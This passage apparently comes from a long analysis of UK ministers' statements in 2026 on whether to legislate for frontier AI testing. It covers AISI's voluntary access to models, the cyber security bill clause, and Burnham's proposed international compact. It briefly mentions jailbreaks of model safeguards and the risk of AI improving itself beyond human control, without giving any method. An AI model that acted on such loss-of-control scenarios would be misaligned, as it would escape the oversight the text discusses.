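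Kendall took up the last of these. "Specifically, I am worried about AI chatbots for kids," she said, and explained how ministers would close the gap in the Online Safety Act. She said they had told Ofcom it had their full backing to use its powers on Grok, and had shown they would act where they found gaps that allowed harm, "at least in terms of online safety for children".

Jones asked whether the plan was therefore "to do it case by case, rather than have an overall statutory responsibility". Kendall said yes. She told the committee that ministers were looking at individual cases "where we can see that this is causing problems", and called this "our approach".

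This went well beyond her evidence in December, which could be read as rejecting only an enormous bill. Jones had asked specifically about the frontier sector, and Kendall accepted on the parliamentary record that the government was not then planning the statutory regime Labour had promised. She still did not say that it had abandoned the manifesto pledge, and nobody asked her to reconcile the pledge with the lack of a plan.

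She and Mian also did not answer Jones's question about a dangerous discovery. Jones wanted to know what happens when a company does not cooperate, but Mian described what happens when one does. AISI had no power to stop a release.

The voluntary approach Mian defended could still give the public much of the benefit of regulation without the delay of passing a law, provided companies give AISI early access and fix the problems it finds. Compulsion might also damage the trust that Clifford had wanted to preserve. The jailbreaks do not prove Mian wrong, since safeguards can become much harder to break without becoming unbreakable. But the evidence for his claim was mostly private, so peers had to take the department's word that the arrangement was working. Past cooperation is also weak evidence of how a company would behave if AISI's advice threatened an important launch.

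Lord Duncan of Springbank also pressed Kendall, saying that most AI companies were foreign and asking whether she would ban one that ignored British values, and what she would do if America pushed back. She returned to the example of Grok and said, "I do not believe in a blanket approach." She believed in being specific about harms, "especially if they are against the law in this country". That test is circular for frontier models, because ministers had not introduced a British law on pre-release testing for developers to break.

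### What the approach reached

Case-by-case legislation did produce results on chatbots. Kendall explained to peers that the Online Safety Act applied to a chatbot if it ran live searches or let users share content with each other, but not if "it is just you and the chatbot". CMS gives the example of Replika, an AI companion app. Ministers proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would bring such services under the rules on illegal content. They also took powers in a bill on children's wellbeing to act on the results of a consultation, launched on 2 March, about children's lives online.

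Both bills became law at the end of April 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, less than five months after Kendall had told MPs about the gap. The Acts mostly gave ministers powers to make rules later, so the detailed duties were still to come. Lauro Fava, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, thought they would further complicate the Online Safety Act, which he considered already too prescriptive. Ministers still moved quickly compared with their progress on the frontier law, because they had a regulator in place, two suitable bills already before Parliament and a harm that every MP understood.

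The case-by-case approach could place duties on developers as well as on the businesses that use their models. Narayan told the human rights committee that model developers would face a separate criminal liability over the ability to create child sexual abuse material.

It placed none on them for dangerous capabilities or loss of control. The cyber security bill that Mian cited would help essential services resist attacks, but it would not require anyone to test whether a new model made attacks easier. Kendall's approach of acting "where we can see that this is causing problems" also meant waiting for a problem to appear. That suits chatbots better than loss of control, where the first case could be a disaster.

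The approach also depends on someone looking for cases. Onwurah asked Narayan whether the government had completed the review of gaps in AI regulation that MPs had requested in 2023. Narayan said he had "not seen a single look that says, 'Where are the gaps on AI?'" His department had examined online safety and found one gap. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had looked for gaps, and offered to write to the committee.

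A duty to submit frontier models for testing would have fitted Kendall's approach, since it was a specific measure for an identified gap. She never explained why she did not include it. In November 2026, four months after leaving office, she discussed experts who expect AI systems to start improving themselves, under the heading "Humans must be in control" in *Prepare or decline* (2026). She had not raised that possibility at Bloomberg or before either committee.

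## April to July 2026: no AI bill in public, work on compulsory testing in private

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger cyber abilities than earlier ones, to selected partners but not to the public. Ministers were proud that AISI had tested it early. The programme they published for the next session of Parliament contained no AI bill. In September, two months after Starmer left office, the Guardian reported that senior ministers had begun work on a law to make testing like AISI's compulsory.

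### Early access to Mythos

On 20 May an MP asked Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, how the government was dealing with Anthropic and whether it would change its cyber security bill in response to the new models. According to Westminster Brief, Narayan praised AISI as "one of the only labs in the world" to have worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Mythos. He said ministers had already extended the bill to data centres because of the cyber risks to them, and would keep it under review.

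Two weeks later Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, told peers that AISI was the only government organisation outside America to receive Mythos for safety testing (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Lloyd, the minister replying, said AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre had published their findings on the model, and that the government had given businesses and regulators further guidance.

Peers drew opposite lessons from the episode. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, thought it showed that AI companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, said Anthropic had held the model back because it was dangerous, but that "a more blindly profit-driven company" might not do the same. Tarassenko worried that a future prime minister could close AISI overnight. He had proposed a private member's bill to make it an independent statutory body, but the bill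 did not come up in the ballot.

Watson had the stronger argument, because Mythos was an easy case for the voluntary system. Anthropic chose to give AISI access and limit the release, so the case didn't test how the system would work with a developer that wanted to do neither. The early warning still gave Britain's defenders valuable time to prepare, but that time depended on a company's decision that no British law required.

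Lloyd also pointed to the cyber security bill, which takes what she called an "all-hazards" approach. The bill names no particular technologies and would require organisations to manage risks to their services, whatever the cause. That should help it stay up to date, but it would put no duties on model developers.

### The King's Speech of 13 May

The King read out the government's plans for the new session a week before Narayan's answers. In the July 2024 King's Speech, ministers had promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models, but the UK government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) does not mention AI.

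The Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) list 37 bills and draft bills, none of which is an AI bill. Starmer's introduction covers steel, energy, defence and leasehold reform but not AI, although he had promised stronger "safety frameworks" in his 2024 introduction. Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) called substantive AI legislation "conspicuous in its absence". Jones (2026) pointed out in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* that the government had "repeatedly committed to new AI legislation of some form".

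Ministers could still introduce a frontier bill despite the omission, because the King said near the end of the speech that "Other measures will be laid before you", which allows for bills not listed in it. The first King's Speech had not included a frontier bill either, but it had stated an intention to legislate. The second did not, so MPs now had no official reason to expect a frontier law before the summer of 2027.

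Ministers did promise a Regulating for Growth Bill, which the King said would "reduce the burden of unnecessary regulation through innovation". In July Blair McDougall, a business minister, called it the "Regulators (Growth Objective) Bill" when speaking to MPs. That was the title of a backbencher's bill from March 2025, according to Westminster Brief's *Regulators (Growth Objective) Bill* (2025).

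The government's bill would strengthen the duty on leading regulators to consider growth, and let ministers tell each of them what growth means in its field. Its other main measure is a set of "sandbox" powers, which would let ministers temporarily relax existing rules so that companies could try out new products on real customers. If a trial went well, ministers could quickly make the rule change permanent.

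The notes say that the bill "is not about deregulation" and include safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights. Their shipping example supports this. Britain's shipping laws assume that a ship has a master and crew on board, which makes it hard to certify one that steers itself, and a supervised trial is a reasonable way to find out which rules should change. But *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), the UK government's guidance for businesses, says the powers would let the government "modify or disapply legislation that is acting as a blocker to innovation and growth". The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones feared a "Henry VIII power grab", in which ministers could change Acts of Parliament without passing new ones.

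The Regulating for Growth Bill, like the AI Growth Lab that DSIT had proposed the previous autumn, could exist alongside a frontier law. But ministers were now using "test" in a different sense. Under the law Kyle had described in 2024, AISI would test a model for dangers before the public could use it. Under the bill, a company would test its own product on the live market, with some of the usual rules suspended.

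### "Where is the Government's AI Bill?"

The Liberal Democrat spokesperson put that question to Narayan on 20 May. He replied that there was "a very clear strategy", the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and that the government had delivered 75 per cent of it. He did not mention a bill. Another MP asked whether it was enough to rely on voluntary commitments through AISI when leading scientists compared the risks to those of nuclear weapons. Narayan listed the laws that apply to AI where people use it and said there were "some voluntary requirements on top of that". Companies can refuse voluntary commitments, so calling them "requirements" made the arrangement sound firmer than it was.

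The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. She said AISI's work before release had not stopped Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, and that even Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, wanted mandatory vetting. Grok was a poor example for her purpose because AISI's tests concentrate on security, so a law that only made them compulsory might not have stopped the images either. Narayan answered that the law already covered many of the images, and added that "of course we have ongoing conversations on further policy".

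Ministers say similar things about almost any subject, and the remark committed Narayan to nothing at the time. Given the Guardian's later report, it may have been the closest any minister came that month to mentioning the work on compulsory testing.

### The reason Lloyd gave

The Lords debate on 4 June produced the fullest explanation of the government's position. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, had asked about the case for a "cross-sector AI regulation bill", which would apply common principles to AI across the economy. Labour had made a much narrower commitment, on the most powerful models, and Watson asked why ministers had dropped it. Clement-Jones called it "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". Baroness Alexander, another Labour peer, asked Lloyd when the consultation would begin and whether the government would require high-risk AI to be tested before deployment.

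Lloyd answered neither of Alexander's questions. She said that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" and that the government had asked 19 regulators in January to publish plans for safe innovation. She praised AISI, which had by then tested more than 30 models, and said Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. This is good evidence that voluntary testing can change what companies do, but it does not show how often companies had ignored AISI's advice.

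Lord Harper, a member of the last Conservative government, said he had still not heard why ministers had changed their approach. But he wrongly described the original promise as one to legislate "for a cross-sector approach", which gave Lloyd an easier question to answer. She said AI was "a general-purpose technology with a wide range of applications", and that regulators understood their own sectors, including the risks and the balance of competition.

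Those are sound reasons to avoid a single rulebook for hospitals, banks and law firms, but they do not justify leaving frontier developers without duties, because no sector regulator supervises the training of a model. DSIT had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same fact in February 2024, when it published its example of the biased recruitment tool. Lloyd said "most", which allowed for an exception, as Narayan's "vast majority" had in January, but she did not say what the exception was. She also did not dispute that the government had dropped its promise.

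Peers also disagreed about what the United States had just done. Alexander said Trump had issued an executive order "compelling" developers to submit new frontier models for review, and asked whether Britain would require testing "as the US has now done". Lord Taylor of Warwick described that week's order as a clearing house for the federal government to vet powerful models before release. He wanted Britain to go further and make its own version "mandatory, not voluntary", which implies that the American one was voluntary. Lloyd did not mention the order in her reply.

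If the order required companies to let the government examine their most powerful models before release, the US had adopted the duty that British ministers had been putting off, partly for fear of American disapproval. If it only invited companies to do so, the US had moved closer to Britain's existing system. Either way, the Trump administration had accepted that governments should examine these models before release, which made it harder to argue that a modest British testing law would offend it.

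### Kendall on winning

Kendall gave two speeches in the second week of June. At an AI adoption summit in the Science Museum on 8 June, she said the government was "determined to win for Britain on AI", and she used the word "risk" mostly about jobs. She admitted that "some jobs are at risk" and that most people expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created (Kendall, 2026, *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*). She announced more than £200 million to help businesses adopt AI, along with a new alliance of employers and unions to protect young people's routes into work.

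The only new law she promised there was the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would provide for the AI Growth Lab. She also rejected calls to "pause AI", arguing that others would then exploit the technology "based on their interests and values, not ours".

The next day Kendall told London Tech Week that Britain was writing its next chapter "on winning the race for our future". *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week* gave a wider list of risks, including defence and national security, inequality and the spread of false information as well as jobs. The published text does not mention Mythos or the loss of human control. She said that some abilities of AI models were doubling every four months to illustrate the dizzying speed of change, but did not use this to argue for new safeguards.

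Kendall included regulation, described as "our pragmatic, not dogmatic, approach", and AISI in a list of national strengths. She had similarly counted light regulation and AISI among Britain's advantages in her Bloomberg speech in January. But in that speech she had also named a company that broke British law and described how she had confronted it. In the published texts of the June speeches, from which officials cut party-political passages, she mentions AI companies only to praise them or to announce support.

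She had also become more ambitious. In January the aim was to adopt AI faster than the rest of the G7, and she had advised against racing America and China to build data centres. By June she was comparing AI policy to Britain's rise from 36th to second in the Olympic medals table, which it achieved by giving the most money to its best sports. She announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. The government's new Sovereign AI fund had already invested in Ineffable, which she introduced as "the new AI superintelligence company". Five days earlier, Watson had told the Lords that he supported a campaign for binding rules because of superintelligence.

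Kyle had also spoken of "winning" in 2024, when he told MPs that democracies needed to "get there first", but he mentioned safety in the same sentence and was promising a law at the time. Kendall argued that the choice was between shaping AI and "being left at its mercy and whim". A duty to submit models for testing would be one way of shaping it. She instead contrasted her plans for investment and skills with the demand to stop AI altogether, which left out the policy in her party's manifesto.

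Most frontier companies are foreign, and the spending was meant to make them depend on British chips or research so that Britain could influence them more easily. Narayan told MPs in July that the strategy should give the country much more leverage "in the next five years". A law that relied on that leverage would come too late for models like Mythos.

### Eight years for the Online Safety Act

Kendall appeared before the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 July, when everyone in the room knew that a new prime minister was coming. According to the committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), MPs put 105 numbered questions to her and Emran Mian, her permanent secretary. They covered physics funding, universities, drug prices, stolen phones and the 2G network. Nobody asked about a law on frontier AI or about compulsory testing, and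 Kendall did not bring up either. Her answer of 3 March, that ministers would go case by case, therefore remained her last word to the committee on AI law.

When asked for her greatest achievements, Kendall named the support for British AI companies, the planned ban on social media for under-16s, and her work for women in science and technology. Emily Darlington, a Labour member, asked how Parliament could keep up with fast-moving technology. Kendall called the present process "unbelievably and probably unacceptably slow". She said the Online Safety Act "has taken eight years" from the first idea and was still not fully in force, and that AI chatbots were hardly around when the debate on it began. She noted that MPs vote on a Finance Bill every year, and was open to any way of acting faster that kept their power to scrutinise ministers.

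She had a point about detailed rules, which companies can find a way round within a month. But her complaint also supports starting early, because if a technology law takes eight years, a government worried about models that do not yet exist has to begin before the danger is obvious. Ministers had never given Parliament a frontier AI bill to consider, or even opened the consultation they promised in July 2024, so Parliament had not caused the delay.

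Kendall was tougher on voluntary promises in other fields. She said social media companies "had their chance to make it safe and they failed". She also said technology companies had three months to stop children taking or sharing nude pictures of themselves, or the government would legislate. She had called platforms in about a voluntary code on violence against women, and agreed that they were not yet keeping to it. Mian said an earlier voluntary arrangement with telecoms companies, over the switch-off of old landlines, "was not crunchy enough". In March he had described voluntary work with frontier AI companies as very successful.

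The comparison is slightly unfair to the ministers, since many frontier developers were cooperating with AISI and the social media platforms had a long record of harm. But a minister loses little by setting a deadline and threatening legislation, and doing so gives companies a reason to keep cooperating. Neither Kendall nor Narayan told frontier developers in public what would happen if they stopped cooperating.

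Samantha Niblett, a Labour MP who founded the group Labour: Women in Tech, told Kendall that women anxious about technology were one of the biggest groups of voters Labour was losing. She said they were "hugely put off by tech bros" and by talk of "growth, adoption and winning the race". Niblett based this on polling by a company called Diffusion, for which she had hosted a launch in Parliament, but gave no figures. She wanted Kendall to say something to these women that was "not the growth story", and praised her for holding Elon Musk to account over Grok.

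Kendall had spoken about winning the race at London Tech Week a month earlier. She did not defend the phrase in her reply, but said that to seize the opportunities "you have to deal with the real risks and challenges", and that she had talked to Starmer about how to speak of both. Her examples of the benefits were better jobs, healthcare and AI tutors. Niblett's criticism suggests that the government's emphasis on growth hurt it politically among its own supporters, as Kyle had feared in 2024 when he argued that people would not take up AI unless they thought it safe.

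### "Not at all ruling out" a statute

That afternoon Narayan gave evidence to another committee, where an MP did ask about the law. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, told him that AISI had no authority to make companies hand over their models and that Britain was relying on "the good graces of the Americans". In the exchange, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Narayan gave the best explanation of any minister that summer for why the government preferred to wait.

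Narayan said the outcome mattered more than legislation. He knew of no country, "certainly outside the United States", that had access to unreleased models because of a statute. He said Britain was the only country besides the United States with such access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it had gained this by building an institute that companies wanted to work with. Anyone who proposed a different method, he argued, had to show that it would work better. But he was "not at all ruling out" that a statutory footing "at some point might be a helpful improvement".

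This was a small change from February, when he had seen "no reason to suggest" that AISI's design needed reform. He still gave no date and did not say what would persuade him.

His argument is strongest on expertise, since an Act cannot create a good laboratory. But he treated the law as a replacement for cooperation, when it could guarantee that companies cooperate. Kyle had proposed to keep the existing arrangement and make it compulsory. The lack of a foreign example shows that such a law is untried, but Britain had no example to follow either when it became the first country to set up a safety institute.

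Narayan also described Britain's access as "very tenuous", because none of these companies was based in the country or trained its models there. Ministers could treat this as a reason to avoid a law, in case it drove the companies away, or as a reason to pass one, because the arrangement was so fragile. He named three companies whose recent core models AISI had evaluated. He did not name Meta or xAI, though both had taken part in the Bletchley agreement.

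Maynard argued that even when AISI had access to a model, it sometimes had too little time to test it. He said AISI could not verify the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a shortened testing period. Narayan disputed this and offered to send the committee details of a "pretty full set of evaluations". A law could have set how long AISI should have with each model.

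Maynard then quoted *AI Scenarios 2030*, a report that AISI and DSIT had helped to write. It warned that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". Narayan said this was one of several scenarios and had a low probability, but that he took it very seriously. He called the risks from these models "the single most important set of risks for our country". Maynard said that Britain could not stop a dangerous model from being released. Narayan agreed, and added that it could not stop capable Chinese models either, because their developers release them openly. He said the country would have to prepare for such models rather than try to contain them.

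That limits what a British law could do, but the reason for one remains, because the closed American models that peers worried about most were ones AISI could test before release.

On 16 July, four days before Starmer left office, a peer pointed out that AISI could not compel companies to engage with it and asked when there would be AI regulation. The minister replied that "we will legislate where we need to" and that context-specific rules were the best way to regulate, according to UK Parliament. She later said the government would always look for gaps in the law and "act if we need to", although Labour had told voters in 2024 that regulation was needed.

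### The law that ministers did not announce

In September the Guardian reported that senior ministers had started work on an AI safety law that would have included compulsory testing before release, and that the plan was lost in the last months of Starmer's premiership. The government had never published this work, so the report is weaker evidence than a statement to Parliament. Kendall did not mention such a law in her June speeches, nor did her ministers in the answers they gave between 20 May and 16 July.

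The report is still plausible. Kyle had offered compulsory testing in 2024, so officials would have had something to start from, and Mythos had given ministers a reason to reconsider it. The report also fits Narayan's shift between February and July. The political timing makes the ending credible too. Jones wrote in the week of the King's Speech that Starmer faced "undoubtedly his sternest political test yet", and a prime minister in that position has little chance of agreeing a new bill with his colleagues, let alone with American companies.

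"Begun work" could mean a few meetings or a draft bill, so it is unclear how far the work departed from what ministers were saying. Departments often prepare laws that ministers decide not to introduce. Nothing that Narayan or Lloyd told Parliament would be false in either case, since "ongoing conversations on further policy" and "not at all ruling out" would both accurately describe a bill in preparation.

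In public, ministers defended having no AI bill by arguing that AISI's access was working and that regulators could handle most risks where people used AI. If senior ministers were at the same time preparing to make testing compulsory for developers, at least some of them thought those arguments were not enough. In that case, when peers asked on 4 June why the government had dropped its promise, ministers could have said it was reconsidering.

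Ministers may have kept quiet to avoid alarming the companies, or because they had already promised a consultation several times and did not want to miss another date. But their silence meant that companies and researchers could not comment on the proposal, and that ministers did not have to explain to MPs why the work had stopped. In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed a "lack of statutory powers for model access" among the gaps in British law.

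## July to December 2026: what the next government said

Andy Burnham abolished DSIT on his second day as prime minister, and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government, took over AI strategy. DSIT had still not begun the frontier AI consultation it first promised in July 2024.

Kanishka Narayan moved to the Cabinet Office and stayed on as AI minister, now attending cabinet. Lord Vallance became chair of a new AI Taskforce that reports to Burnham, and Baroness Lloyd was cyber minister. All three had defended Starmer's AI policy in Parliament, which helps explain why the new government kept so much of its wording.

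Some specialists feared that the break-up would delay the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was due for detailed scrutiny in the Lords in September. Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons said the break-up raised "practical questions about continuity" in the team behind the bill. The bill continued through Parliament, and the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). By then ministers had used the bill to seek powers over AI developers.

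### Narayan before and after

Under Starmer, Narayan had moved slowly towards accepting that a law might help. In January 2026 he wrote that the government would "not hesitate to act" if evidence showed a need, and in February he saw no reason to reform AISI. In July he was "not at all ruling out" putting AISI on a statutory footing.

By September, ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee. This was broader than his July remark but no more specific. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, had already reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. According to Stan (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, Narayan also said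 that testing was not enough and that countries had to build up their defences.

At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer that trains a model on unlicensed work risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban. Narayan's argument also did not address the models that worried Parliament, which came from abroad. He had told MPs in July that none of the leading American companies trained its models in Britain.

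He gave a fuller account on 12 October, in a speech at Imperial College London and a written statement to MPs. In February he had welcomed the move away from the Bletchley summit's talk of "super long-term risk", but in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) he spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". According to *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026), he also said a major cyber attack like a recent breach of Australia's health systems was "likely, if not inevitable" in Britain.

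His promise about the law barely differed from the one made under Starmer. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, adding that "we won't look to law alone". Four days before Starmer left office, a minister had told a peer that "we will legislate where we need to". Neither explained what would make a law necessary.

Narayan supported his case with the history of factory inspection. He said early laws to protect children in mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it appointed four inspectors in 1833. He concluded that protecting people takes expert institutions as well as laws. The example supports Kyle's plan of 2024 better than Narayan's own policy, because an Act of Parliament created those inspectors and let them enter a mill without the owner's consent. AISI still needed a developer's permission to examine a model before release.

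In the written statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told MPs that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks, whereas in March his colleagues had told peers that relying on collaboration with the companies was working very well. But he offered no way for AISI to test a model without the developer's cooperation. He wrote that ministers had been working with the companies and the US government to "retain" AISI's access to unreleased models, and that AISI was now testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

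"Regain" might have been more accurate. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) cites a Financial Times report from September that Anthropic did not offer AISI its new Claude Mythos 5.1. The day before Narayan's speech, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed reports that the White House was reversing a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models.

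In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan also told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." Sixteen companies had promised much the same in Seoul in May 2024, but more than two years later a British minister could still only ask them to do it.

### The clause in the cyber security bill

In his 12 October statement, Narayan told MPs that ministers were considering how the cyber security bill could guard against AI risks, including loss of control. He mentioned reporting near misses, learning from incidents and reducing AI risks that spread across organisations. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment, which it said would help officials understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from recurring (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber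 threats*). Regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the powers go much further than this description suggests. The government would have broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to test their own models. It could impose sanctions on companies that refused.

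The clause would reach these companies through their customers. The bill protects essential services such as energy, health and water, and covers companies they depend on. Smith explains that if an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, both the model and its developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier. This could also apply to openly released models.

Smith opposed the clause and described the most that ministers could do with it. How they would use it depended on regulations they had not yet written. But Smith's account is compatible with the government's, because officials who want to know why an AI system failed need some way to examine it. Ministers emphasised the purpose of the clause and said much less about the powers it contained.

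If Smith is right, the clause came closer to Labour's manifesto pledge than anything Starmer's ministers had put before Parliament. It still differed from Kyle's measure, which would have covered developers because their models were powerful. The October clause would not cover a developer with no links to an essential service, however dangerous its model. It is also unclear whether officials could demand to see an unreleased model, since no service would yet depend on it.

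Ministers had also reversed Starmer's sequence of testing first and regulating later by asking Parliament for the powers before consulting on the details. This was faster, but it left Parliament little time for scrutiny. Smith complained that the government had tabled the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments and expected 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. Kyle had wanted to avoid a "Christmas tree bill", but the government was now adding an AI measure to a bill about something else.

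An opposition MP had raised part of the idea under Starmer, so ministers could have started earlier. On 5 February 2026 the Conservative Ben Spencer proposed an amendment saying that incident reports should state whether a machine-learning system had failed in a way new to the sector, even if someone had prevented the harm (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). Such failures are the near misses Narayan wanted to identify in October. As late as June, Lloyd was recommending the bill for its "all-hazards" approach.

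### Burnham and the "Manchester Compact"

On 30 November Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the Commons select committees question the prime minister. He said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", where AI could improve itself without human direction. The official account is *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

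Burnham relied on a letter that he had asked AISI to publish. Its researchers "remain highly uncertain", but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

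Kyle had given a similar warning in Munich in 2025, but Starmer's main speech on AI had been mostly about opportunity. Burnham made control his main theme. He had a more immediate reason, because a cyber attack had just forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline, and he said there was evidence that AI had assisted it.

His main proposal was an international agreement on AI safety, which he called the "Manchester Compact". He wants it to be agreed by members of the G20 group of large economies, whose presidency Britain takes over in 2027. Under the compact, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how they manage those risks. The compact would also aim to keep AI useful to the public and out of the hands of criminals.

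In Britain he promised to pass the cyber security bill and to chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He also pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI and improving cyber defences. He did not announce a frontier AI law, but he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

Burnham was therefore seeking abroad an outside check on frontier models, similar to the one Kyle had once planned to require at home. There is a good case for seeking it through the G20, because the United States and China are both members and their companies build most frontier models. But G20 agreements are not legally binding, so each country would have to make its own companies comply. Britain would be asking others to do so without a frontier testing law of its own.

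The timetable is also slow for a danger Burnham called urgent. The leaders meet in Manchester in November 2027, and he accepted that the world could not wait until then. AISI was due to publish details of new standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. The standards will need to be more precise than Burnham's four principles. Starmer's government refused to sign a declaration in Paris in 2025 partly because it lacked "practical clarity".

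Under Starmer, Baroness Twycross had said that the promised British law had to take a global approach to AI security. Burnham proposed a global approach but did not propose the law.

### Reynolds on losing access

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, explained on the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* why the government would not pass such a law. He said it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Press Association). It would be "counterproductive", he said, if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models". He gave the same answer about forcing companies to submit models for independent testing (Faisal 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*).

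Starmer's ministers had never rejected compulsory testing so plainly. Kyle had promised it, and Kendall had confirmed only that the government was acting case by case. Narayan had left the question open, while other ministers had reportedly worked in private on a law requiring tests. Reynolds went on television to defend having no law, two years after Kyle had said that nobody could "go on TV and justify" a purely voluntary code.

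His reason, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026), was that Britain depended on advanced American systems and should avoid measures that made them harder to access. Unnamed Labour sources had already said in 2025 that ministers feared a law would put off AI companies, and Narayan had called AISI's access to models "very tenuous" in July 2026. Reynolds stated this kind of concern more openly and extended it from investment and testing to whether Britain could use the models at all.

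That is a serious concern, because if Britain required a test before release, a company might launch its model elsewhere first. Criminals abroad could then use it to attack British hospitals and companies before the people defending them had access to it. Smith had made a similar argument in October, pointing out that someone had just used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites.

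The available figures suggest, though, that a law would have only a modest effect on model releases. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU, which has a much broader AI law. Britain had no frontier law, so the delays there must have had other causes. These figures cannot show how Washington would respond to a British testing law, which may be the greater risk. But AISI had already lost access to a leading model that September, even though Britain had no such law.

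Reynolds's argument is also hard to reconcile with the October clause. If any legal duty to test could make Britain lose access, so could a power to make foreign developers test their models. Ministers might answer that the clause is meant to protect essential services and that they would use it sparingly. But it would still be a British law that applied to companies abroad, and Reynolds objected to Britain legislating alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

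Instead of a new law, he offered preparation, work with other countries and a "sovereign capability" that would make Britain less dependent on foreign models. Narayan had already advised people on 2 December to open a second bank account in case of cyber attacks, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). The rest, including the reliance on sector regulators, closely resembled the policy of Starmer's last months.

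## What companies, safety researchers and Parliament took from the wording

In December 2026, Jonathan Reynolds said Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passed a testing law, a prediction about how American companies and their government would react. By then, companies, safety researchers and Parliament had spent two and a half years reacting to what ministers said about such a law. Companies had to judge whether to prepare for new duties, researchers whether to work on the design of those duties, and MPs whether to wait for the government's bill.

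### What business heard

Frontier companies said little in public about each change of wording, so the clearest evidence of how businesses interpreted these changes comes from law firms' notes to clients. The lawyers expected a law for longer than most people who heard the speeches. A&O Shearman and Hogan Lovells were still forecasting one around the time of Starmer's "test first" speech, and Lewis Silkin concluded only a year later that the promises had produced little. These notes record what lawyers advised, which may differ from what their clients did, and law firms have some interest in telling clients that new rules are coming.

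Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with companies, but they describe the purpose of each meeting in only a few words, so readers can learn almost nothing from them about what a company asked for.

The Tony Blair Institute came closer to the industry's opinion, because it involved companies as well as academics and campaigners in its September 2024 paper on the planned bill. It called the Seoul commitments sensible and "supported by industry". But it advised ministers to do more than write existing promises into an Act, because some of them would be hard to turn into legal duties. Two months later Kyle proposed almost exactly what the institute had advised against, and presented it to the industry as a reassurance.

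Under the Seoul promises, companies write their own risk thresholds. If the law punished a company for breaching its threshold, the company would have good reason to write a lenient one. That is why a developer could welcome Kyle's promise to leave the code unchanged, and why a specialist in regulation would worry about it.

The likely effect of a British law on American developers also changed within months. When the institute published its paper, the leading companies were already subject to Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Ritchie and colleagues explain in their history of British policy that the order required developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests to the US government. A British duty would have added to that obligation, but after Trump repealed the order in January 2025, it would have required American companies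 to do something their own government no longer required.

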